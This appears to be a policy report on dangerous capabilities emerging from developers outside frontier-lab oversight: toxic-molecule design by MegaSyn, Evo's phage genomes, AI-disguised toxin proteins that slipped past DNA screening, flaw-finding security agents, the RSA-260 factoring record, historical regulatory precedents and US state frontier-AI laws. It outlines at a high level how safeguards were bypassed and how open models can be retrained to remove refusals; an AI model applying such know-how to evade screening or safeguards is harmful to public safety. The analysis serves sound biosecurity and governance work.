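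Lumine 2 uses a keyboard and mouse, the same inputs that any program on a desktop computer accepts. Further training could therefore in principle turn a game agent into one that operates office software or a control panel at a power station, though Zou's tests cover only games. Language-model agents can already use computers and have much more knowledge of the software than game agents do.

Robotics companies that want better planning will probably get it the way OpenVLA's developers did, by starting from a stronger language model. A robot maker could replace a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 with the best open-weight model of 2026 and greatly improve its robot's planning without a training run large enough to reach a compute threshold. The language model's developer might have tested whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but usually not while it was controlling a robot.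 The robot maker would test whether the robot does its intended job safely, such as loading a dishwasher, but might not test what else it could now plan to do.

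## Have specialist biology and security firms already built dangerous systems?

Specialist developers have built systems that can do some of the tasks involved in causing mass harm, in some cases without using a general-purpose model. In 2022 a drug-discovery company's model designed thousands of probable poisons, which the company never made. A research institute's models have since designed viruses that work in the laboratory, though they infect only bacteria. Security start-ups are closer to a usable dangerous capability because their agents find flaws in real software, but much of that ability comes from models they rent from frontier developers.

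### Forty thousand toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, searches for new medicines with MegaSyn, a model that proposes molecules. Other models predict whether each molecule would act on the disease and how toxic it would be. The search normally favours molecules that look effective and penalises those that look toxic. While preparing a talk for a Swiss government laboratory's conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers reversed the penalty so that the search favoured toxic molecules.

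*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in less than six hours the company's own server produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the chosen level of toxicity. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these. Many others were new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

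The reappearance of VX is good evidence that the model had learned something real about toxicity, but it gave an attacker nothing new, since chemists have known about VX since the 1950s. The new molecules might be more useful to an attacker, but nobody knows whether they would work, because the researchers made none of them and predictions of toxicity can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in the training data.

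An attacker would also have to make the substance and spread it, and earlier attempts have struggled with these steps. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo knew the formula for sarin, another nerve agent, and had trained chemists and plenty of money. But the sarin it used in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway was impure, and the attack killed just over a dozen people. The cult's main problem was making and spreading the sarin, and a better list of molecules would not have solved it.

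The experiment is more worrying as evidence that a specialised developer needs few resources. If the server was no faster than one A100 chip, the six-hour run took fewer than 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. This excludes training the models, but the researchers used public data and say that similar software is freely available. They also admit that, despite decades in the field, they had never thought about misuse before the invitation, so a company like theirs would have had no reason to test its model for dangerous capabilities.

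### Designing a virus from scratch

Newer models can design whole genomes. The best known are Evo and Evo 2 from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. They learn in the same way as language models, but predict the next letter of DNA (A, C, G or T) instead of the next word. To write new DNA, the model draws one letter at a time from its predicted probabilities. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters. By the 6ND rule:

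C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold and two-thirds of the main training run for DeepSeek-V3. Few biology models have used nearly as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports a range of about 10^17 to 10^24 operations for models whose training compute is known, and argues that the supply of good data limits progress more than computing power does.

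In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, a harmless phage with only about 5,400 letters of DNA. They built and tested about 300 designs. Sixteen produced working phages that differed substantially from known ones, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Doctors may eventually use designed phages against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

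About one design in 20 worked. That rate is good enough for phages, because a failed design wastes few resources and a successful one quickly kills the bacteria in a dish. A virus that infects people is much harder to design. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, and tests in a dish cannot show whether a new virus would spread through a population. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. A secret weapons programme would not publish its results, however. The review also warns that laboratory automation is making it easier to turn designs into organisms.

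Biological tools show no sign of a sudden jump in capability in 2026. In its spring survey, NTI, an American think tank that works on nuclear and biological threats, described their progress as steady and incremental.

### Disguised proteins and DNA orders

A designer who wants a physical protein or virus usually has to order DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft tested whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein well enough to pass this screening.

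*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes a test of DNA screening software. The researchers used freely available design models to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins. Each version had a different sequence but was meant to keep the original's shape, and so perhaps its function. The researchers then ran the corresponding DNA through several screening programs, and thousands passed undetected.

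The team worked with the programs' suppliers to fix the problem. GlobalSpec, an engineering news service, reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, meaning those that looked most likely to keep their function. The designs existed only on a computer, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

The defenders had plenty of time in this case. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz lists a Microsoft technical report on the problem from October 2023, two years before the *Science* paper. The team could arrange repairs before telling the public because it had found the weakness itself. Microsoft is a frontier developer by most definitions, but any university group could run the specialised models used in the test. Another group could therefore have discovered the same weakness and said nothing.

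### Which biology models have safeguards?

Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. The argument depends on the attacker's expertise. A chatbot could help a novice make a known virus, whereas a design tool could help an expert make something worse than any known virus. There are far fewer experts, but they are also the most able to do the laboratory work.

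RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research groups, assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. They put 13 in a "Red" category of high concern and 15 in an "Amber" category that needs case-by-case review, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They worried, for example, about tools that predict which mutations would help a pandemic virus escape people's immunity, although vaccine designers want the same predictions. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) says that AI biological tools in general could speed up work on vaccines and also help someone get round existing ones. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute, and does not mean that anyone has misused it.

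Epoch AI's much larger count covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, of which only 3.2% have any documented safeguard. That figure overstates how often specialist models have safeguards, because the count includes frontier chatbots. Of these chatbots, 95% have safeguards, compared with only 1.4% of the other models.

Epoch AI's percentages imply that only about 17 specialised models have any safeguard. About 11 were given further training to make misuse harder, six were trained on data that excludes dangerous sequences, and one filters requests or outputs during use. Similar arithmetic suggests that only about a dozen specialised models had a documented risk assessment before release. Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards on fewer than 3% of models. The two counts cover different sets of models, but neither suggests that safeguards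 are becoming normal.

Many of these models, such as one that predicts the shape of a harmless enzyme, need no safeguards. But small-molecule design, which is what MegaSyn does, is one of the two largest categories in the database. The database relies on published papers, mostly from universities, and Epoch AI says it has little insight into the models that biotech and drug companies build for their own use. Nobody would have known about the reversed penalty if Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not disclosed it.

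The safeguards that do exist can be weak. Evo 2's developers left certain viral sequences out of its training data, but its weights are public, and Epoch AI notes that someone with the right data can train a missing ability back into an open-weight model. NTI instead recommends managed access, where the developer checks who users are and adjusts their access to the risk. This works only if people have to use the model through the developer's own service, which is the case for only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database.

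RAND is building a continuously updated successor to the index. It will search for new tools automatically, publish summaries and give trusted governments more detail. It will still depend on technical descriptions, so it will probably miss any tool that a company never describes.

### Start-ups that find software flaws

Companies hire the best-known security start-ups to find flaws in their software before criminals do, but the same skill can help an attacker.

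XBOW, an American start-up, built an AI agent that tests websites for security flaws. The agent looks for a weakness, tries to exploit it, studies the response and tries again. A separate check then confirms that the flaw is real. In June 2025 the agent reached the top of the American rankings on HackerOne, a service that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, after submitting about 1,000 reports. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them.

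XBOW's agent relies on models trained by other companies for its reasoning. In July 2025 XBOW described an agent that switched at random between Anthropic's and Google's models during a task, and solved more test problems than an agent using either model alone. The next month it reported a large improvement from using OpenAI's GPT-5. XBOW's own software matters too, but the agent improves when the underlying models improve.

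AISLE looks for flaws in source code. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project, whose software protects much of the world's internet traffic, published fixes for 12 security flaws, all of which AISLE's system had found. OpenSSL rated most of them low in severity, but any new flaw in this code is hard to find because experts had already searched it for decades.

AISLE says its system can use many models, so it may depend less on any one supplier. Stanislav Fort, one of its founders, argued in April 2026 that the system around the model matters more than the model. He gave eight other models, some of them small and open-weight, code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. All eight recognised one of Mythos's best-known finds, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

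The test was much easier than the original task, because Fort had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system. AISLE replies that ordinary software can do much of the narrowing down. If so, a start-up could build a capable flaw-finder on a downloaded model without any frontier developer knowing. XBOW's system was already good but improved greatly with GPT-5, which is evidence against this. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the view that its own software matters most.

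### The 862-bit record

Cognition is an American start-up that makes Devin, an agent that writes software. On 3 September 2026 its engineer Eric Lu set a code-breaking record by finding the two prime factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on such numbers being hard to factor, because anyone who can factor the number in a public key can read the messages it protects.

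Lu used a known method, the general number field sieve. To factor a number N, it looks for two different numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. Then N divides (x − y)(x + y), and x − y often shares a factor with N. For example, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 91. The difference 10 − 3 is 7, and 91 is 7 × 13.

The method finds such a pair by collecting billions of "relations", each of which records how certain related numbers break down into small primes. It then works out which relations to multiply together to get two squares. Nobody could find a pair for a 260-digit number by trial and error. Lu's run collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, according to kjfriedo's summary in the Czech technology press, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The whole calculation would have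 taken a single GPU about 4,900 days, but it ran on enough chips to finish in about two weeks. Lu put the cost at about $414,000.

Devin agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the runs. Lu says he made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best public methods. He presents this as good engineering and not as a new mathematical attack. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the previous record in 2020, called the result "certainly feasible" in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

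A standard formula shows how far this is from breaking modern encryption. The work needed to factor N grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By the formula, RSA-260, which has 862 bits, is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as the 829-bit record from 2020. Thomé estimated about three times. A 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would be about 80 times as hard as RSA-260 and would cost about $32 million to factor, based on Lu's costs. A modern 2,048-bit key would be about 90 billion times as hard as RSA-260.

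The record therefore threatens only outdated keys, and only organisations with a lot of chips could attack them this way. Even so, it is notable that an outside developer did this first. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number 16 days later. Unless Lu's agents were running on a leading developer's model, this case goes against the hope that the leading developers will meet each new danger first and so give everyone else some warning.

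### Whose model does the work?

Devin can run on several companies' models, so its name doesn't settle that question. Cognition rebuilt it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and since September 2026 customers have been able to use OpenAI's models in it through their ChatGPT plans. Cognition also has its own models, including SWE-1.7, released in July 2026, which it built on Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It built SWE-2, released a week after the factoring record, on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-2* (2026). Cognition could well have been using SWE-2 internally before then.

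Cognition can afford this kind of work. TLDR AI (2026) reports that investors valued it at $48 billion in September 2026, and that leasing a cluster of Nvidia servers could lead it to spend $800 million more than it takes in this year. Cursor, another programming company, also built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot confirmed only after others had reported it (Willison, 2026).

| System | What it did | Model underneath | Can the model's supplier cut it off? |
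|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSyn | designed toxic molecules | the company's own | there is no supplier |
| Evo and Evo 2 | designed working phages | the institute's own | there is no supplier |
| XBOW's agent | found flaws in websites | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | yes |
| AISLE's system | found flaws in OpenSSL | can use many models | only if the model is rented |
| Devin on Claude or an OpenAI model | writes software | rented | yes |
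| Devin on SWE-2 | writes software | modified Kimi K3 | no, once Cognition has the weights |

When a firm rents its model, rules for the supplier also affect the firm to some extent. The supplier has usually tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and it can see the firm's requests and close its account. But legitimate security testing looks much like an attack, so the supplier may struggle to tell them apart. If an agent switches between two suppliers' models, as XBOW's did, each supplier sees only part of the work. The supplier's tests may also miss what its model can do inside a well-designed system.

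When a firm downloads a model, the original developer loses control over it. Cognition said that Kimi K2.7 carried out 87% of a set of tasks that other models refuse on human-rights grounds, and that it trained SWE-1.7 to be more trustworthy. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could not have stopped another company from training the model to be less trustworthy. The same is true in biology. Of the 253 models in Epoch AI's database that started from an existing one, 58 used ESM-2, a protein model that Meta released in 2022. Meta is a frontier developer, but the rules it follows for its large language models do not let it control what the developers of those 58 models do.

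When an organisation trains its own model, as the Arc Institute and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did, nobody upstream can check it. Oversight then has to come from the organisation itself, its funders or a later step such as screening DNA orders.

A single system can also combine a rented model with a specialised one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines general-purpose agents that operate biological design tools. Such an agent could choose the right tool, run it and interpret the results for someone who couldn't do so alone. If the agent runs on a rented model, the model's supplier has a chance to notice a dangerous request and refuse it. But a trained biologist can run the same tool without the agent, so the supplier would never see the request.

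## When have dangerous capabilities appeared in sectors that nobody was watching?

In several well-known cases since the 1970s, officials watched one group of organisations while an important capability came from another. The sources included university mathematicians, an insurance company, a virology laboratory, a tiny start-up and the makers of video-game hardware. Only the virology case comes close to a dangerous capability in the sense used for AI, although the insurance company helped deepen a worldwide financial crisis. But all five cases show how officials learn of unexpected developments and how long they take to respond.

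### Public-key cryptography, 1976

Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried mainly about other governments. Few university researchers studied the subject.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the numbers 2 and 11, which needn't be secret. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends Bob 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends Alice 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power of 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is the shared key. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 5. If the numbers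 are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from them to the key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon followed with RSA, the system behind the factoring records of 2026.

The NSA found out about this work because the researchers published it. An internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, records that the agency regarded the technique as classified, though Diffie and Hellman had seen no secret material. In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned the engineering society publishing Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. The society held its next symposium anyway, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to make sure that the universities would provide a defence in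 court. The government took no action, and the NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress research.

In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. A group of academics and officials then settled on voluntary review, in which researchers could choose whether to show the NSA their papers before publication. Export controls on encryption products were stricter and probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the government relaxed most of them in 2000, when free encryption software had already been on the internet for years.

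However, British intelligence had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had the basic idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks devised a version of RSA in 1973, according to *nsam 160*, a web page by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes. Officials were surprised that outsiders could also discover the technique.

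### AIG and the non-banks, 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators put most of their effort into banks. State regulators watched the insurance subsidiaries of AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, but the company's trouble came mainly from AIG Financial Products, a unit with a few hundred staff in Connecticut and London.

The unit sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the bond's issuer fails to pay. Insurers have to hold reserves against such promises, but American law did not treat swaps as insurance, and Congress exempted most of them from regulation in 2000. By mid-2008 AIG had sold protection on about $440 billion of debt. Many of the contracts required it to hand over cash as security if the bonds lost value or its own credit rating fell. By mid-September both had happened,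 and AIG was running out of cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent a collapse, and public support later grew to about $180 billion.

AIG owned a small savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, was formally responsible for supervising the whole group. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded that the agency had not recognised the risk in AIG's swaps and lacked the ability to supervise such a complex company.

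In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can designate a non-bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve. According to the Federal Register (2023), it can do so if either the company's financial distress or its activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, General Electric's lending arm, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife.

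MetLife sued and won. The judge accepted that the company was eligible for designation but called the process "fatally flawed", according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). The council had defined the law's key phrases in its own guidance years earlier, but Collyer (2016) found in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that it then departed from two of those definitions. It had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into difficulty and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018.

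The council itself released the other three companies, the last in October 2018. The General Electric unit is the best evidence that designation can work. It sold most of its business and became much less of a threat to the financial system, and the council released it in 2016.

### Horsepox from ordered DNA, 2017

Governments have guarded smallpox closely since the world eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep the virus, and a 2004 American law makes building it without permission a crime. Related viruses got less attention. Horsepox, which may be extinct, was not regulated in the United States, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

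This mattered because companies that make DNA to order relied heavily on lists of regulated pathogens when deciding which orders to question. In 2010, the US health department was preparing voluntary screening guidance and was asked to cover more than the listed pathogens. It declined, so the guidance had the same gaps as the lists. One reason was that nobody could reliably tell from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous. Epstein and colleagues add that restricting the DNA of an organism that people could legally acquire could have seemed illogical.

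A group at the University of Alberta in Canada recreated horsepox from ten large pieces of manufactured DNA (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018, *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*). The work cost about $100,000 and took about six months, much of it spent waiting for the DNA, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*. Experts had thought poxviruses were too large and complicated to build this way. Epstein and colleagues think the same strategy would probably work for smallpox.

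The researchers disclosed the project themselves, to a World Health Organization committee in late 2016; screening did not bring it to light. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that helped to fund the project, announced a smallpox vaccine based on the virus in March 2017. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, judged the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. If he is right, the project had little benefit to weigh against its risk.

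American officials began to revise the screening guidance in 2018, let the work lapse and started again in 2020. The 2023 version also covered harmful sequences from unlisted organisms but was still voluntary. A further framework was due to bind federally funded researchers from April 2025, but President Trump rescinded it that May. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It takes full effect in October 2027.

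Voluntary screening had mixed results. In 2024 three researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to sell them disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. An industry group replied that the companies had reason to trust the customer because they knew the orders were linked to well-known MIT laboratories.

The new policy is stricter. A government institute will test the screening software, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. If a company funded another project like the horsepox one in Canada, the policy probably wouldn't apply unless the laboratory also had American federal grants. Bills that would cover every supplier are still before Congress. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules on market access could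 spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

### Clearview AI, 2020

In the 2010s, campaigners and regulators who worried about face recognition mostly watched large companies. Facebook faced a lawsuit over its photo tagging, and researchers tested IBM's and Microsoft's systems for racial bias. Google had already decided not to release an app that could identify a stranger from a photograph. Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that this was the only technology the company had built and then held back.

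Clearview AI, a New York start-up, released an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces. Its co-founder Hoan Ton-That had previously made a phone game and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos. Clearview's system turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest lists in a database. The basic methods were in published research, so the company's main advantage was its willingness to copy photographs from social networks and other websites without permission. By early 2020 it had about three billion photographs, and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the app.

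The public learned about the app in January 2020 from Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*, who had been tipped off by someone who obtained police documents through a public-records request. Hundreds of police forces knew about the app before most regulators did, but they had no duty to inform the regulators.

Older laws were the first to affect Clearview. Illinois had required consent for collecting face data since 2008, and in 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States. In Europe, privacy regulators in four countries fined it more than €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview, which has no office there, disputed their authority, and the Dutch regulator complained that earlier fines had not changed its conduct. In February 2025, the EU's AI Act began to ban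 building face databases from indiscriminately copied images, by which time Clearview said it had more than 50 billion images.

The Illinois law was more effective because it applied to anyone who collected face data, however small or obscure, and because the company had customers and assets within reach of American courts.

### Gaming cards, 2012

Governments had restricted exports of powerful computers since the Cold War, mainly because such machines were used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. They paid some attention to games too. In 2000 Japan required permits for larger shipments of Sony's PlayStation 2, because its graphics were fast enough that someone might use it to help guide a missile.

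The measure of computing power was a bigger problem. From 2006, American rules rated computers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. Gaming cards are much faster at 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for graphics and for training neural networks. A cluster of gaming cards could therefore have a low rating and still be very good for AI.

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. In the main annual competition, the right answer was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. At full rated speed, the two cards could have performed about 1.6 × 10^18 operations in six days, about a six-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

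AI researchers noticed at once, and Google hired all three within months. Governments had little reason to act, since sorting photographs is not dangerous. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The rule covered only chips that had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In 2023 the government closed that gap, and the new limits also covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia then released a slightly slower RTX 4090 for China.

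US export controls on advanced chips had some effect, since DeepSeek's founder named them as his main problem in 2024. But they came a decade after AlexNet, and by then High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, already had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

### Capabilities that arose under watch

These five cases are well known because they surprised people. A list of surprises makes danger seem to come from unexpected places, just as a list of plane crashes makes flying seem dangerous.

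Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. Nine countries have them, and foreign intelligence services were watching most of their programmes long before the first test. No company or terrorist group has built one, mainly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to make.

Even in the nuclear field, officials got important things wrong. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and American aircraft detected the fallout within days. In Iraq, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material the government had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the inspectors' agency adopted a new agreement that lets them visit undeclared sites in countries that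 accept it.

Trouble also came from regulated companies in 2008. Washington Mutual, which collapsed nine days after the AIG rescue, was a savings bank, the kind of company the Office of Thrift Supervision was set up to supervise. Similarly, in AI, Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws came from Anthropic, a recognised frontier developer.

One reason for the difference may be that some capabilities need a scarce, bulky material such as uranium, and the few organisations that can get it are fairly easy to identify. By contrast, synthesising horsepox took $100,000 and some ordinary mail orders of DNA, and Clearview needed public photographs and published methods. AIG is an exception, because it was one of the largest companies in the world but its supervisor failed to understand what it was selling.

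### What would a fair sample need?

To build a fair sample, a researcher might list every new means of causing mass harm since 1945, whether or not it came as a surprise and regardless of who developed it, and then work out where each first appeared. To avoid hindsight, the researcher would have to use documents written before each one appeared to judge who was being watched. The sample would also need unwatched sectors where nothing dangerous happened, which historians have little reason to write about.

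"Watched" would need a definition too. AIG had a supervisor, but its swaps received little scrutiny. Congress had foreseen in 2004 that someone might build the smallpox virus, but the screening lists left out related viruses. A researcher could count either case as watched or unwatched, and with only five cases that choice could decide the result.

Even a perfect sample would answer two separate questions: how likely each company is to produce a dangerous capability, and what share of those capabilities comes from unwatched companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 watched companies produce eight dangerous capabilities and 10,000 unwatched companies produce two. A watched company is then 4,000 times as likely as an unwatched one to produce a dangerous capability, so a regulator with one spare inspector should send them to a watched company. But if the regulator looked only at those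 10, it would miss a fifth of the capabilities. The five historical cases show that the real share from unwatched companies isn't zero, but not how large it is.

A count of known cases is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the most secretive developers, who are the hardest to regulate. We know about all five cases because somebody published a paper, announced a product, ran out of money or talked to a reporter. GCHQ kept its version of public-key cryptography secret for more than 20 years, and a private company with a similar advantage might never disclose it.

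### Lists lag, and powers to extend them go unused

Officials took about two to ten years to produce binding rules in four of the five cases, and in the fifth the review of research papers remained voluntary.

| Capability | Became widely known | First new binding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | none on publishing research | no rule |
| AIG's swaps | September 2008 | US law of July 2010; first designations in July 2013 | 2 years; 5 years to the first designations |
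| Horsepox from ordered DNA | March 2017 | US funding policy, in full force October 2027 | 10 years |
| Clearview's face search | January 2020 | EU ban on indiscriminate copying, February 2025 | 5 years |
| AI training on gaming cards | autumn 2012 | US export controls, October 2022 | 10 years |

Some of the delay was reasonable. Export controls on graphics cards would have been hard to justify in 2012. Hasty rules can also do damage. DNA companies feared that the 2004 smallpox law, which covers viruses sharing more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, might also cover the virus used in the vaccine.

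The American experience with non-banks suggests that a legal power to add names to a list may not shorten the delay, though in theory it should. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the Financial Stability Oversight Council has designated no company for more than a decade. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by government inspectors, found that the council's committee on designations was supposed to meet every quarter but did not meet at all between December 2019 and July 2024. The council explained that there were no meetings because it had selected no company for designation. The inspectors suggested requiring meetings only when a company is under detailed review.

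This doesn't prove that the power has failed, because CIGFO found that other committees were monitoring risks regularly, and there may have been no company that needed designating. Designation also puts a company at a disadvantage, since its competitors can go on selling the same products without the extra costs. In 2019 the council therefore decided to deal with risky activities first and designate individual companies only if that was not enough.

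But the council's policy has since changed with the party in power. It dropped the 2019 approach in 2023 and proposed in March 2026 to bring most of it back, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The council would again have to show that the benefits of a designation justified its costs, and assess how likely the company was to get into trouble. A new step would give the company and its regulators a chance to fix the problem, normally within 180 days. The guidance was still not final in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). An account of the council's September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions neither final guidance nor any designation.

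AI laws that let a regulator designate a model or company could meet the same obstacles. A regulator can reduce the legal risk by following its own criteria, which the council failed to do with MetLife. But evidence would be harder to get than it was for the council, which had MetLife's published accounts and still lost in court. An AI regulator trying to designate a trading firm for a dangerous unreleased model might have to make its case without having tested the model.

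## Which of these developers do current laws cover?

Of six developers like those in the earlier sections, American state laws would cover only a trading firm that trains a very large general-purpose model, even if it never releases the model. The EU's AI Act covers DeepSeek and probably Ubiquant's coding model, though with light duties, and it is unclear whether the Act covers the trading firm. Neither the state laws' nor the Act's rules for powerful models cover a price-prediction model, a recommender or a protein-design model, however much compute it uses.

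California's law and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The American state tests

Under California's SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took over 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. That total includes operations used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and other material changes to the model. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

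Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include companies under common control. For example, Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the fund High-Flyer, so High-Flyer's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's total.

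The law applies to frontier developers whatever their revenue, but those with higher revenue must do more. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when it deploys one, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

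A company could be a frontier developer without being a large one. H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would need about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could pay for that with investors' money. In New York it would be subject to the lighter duties, but the state's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

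New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". The laws differ more in what they require of covered developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
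| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | no | yes | yes |
| Large developers need a yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

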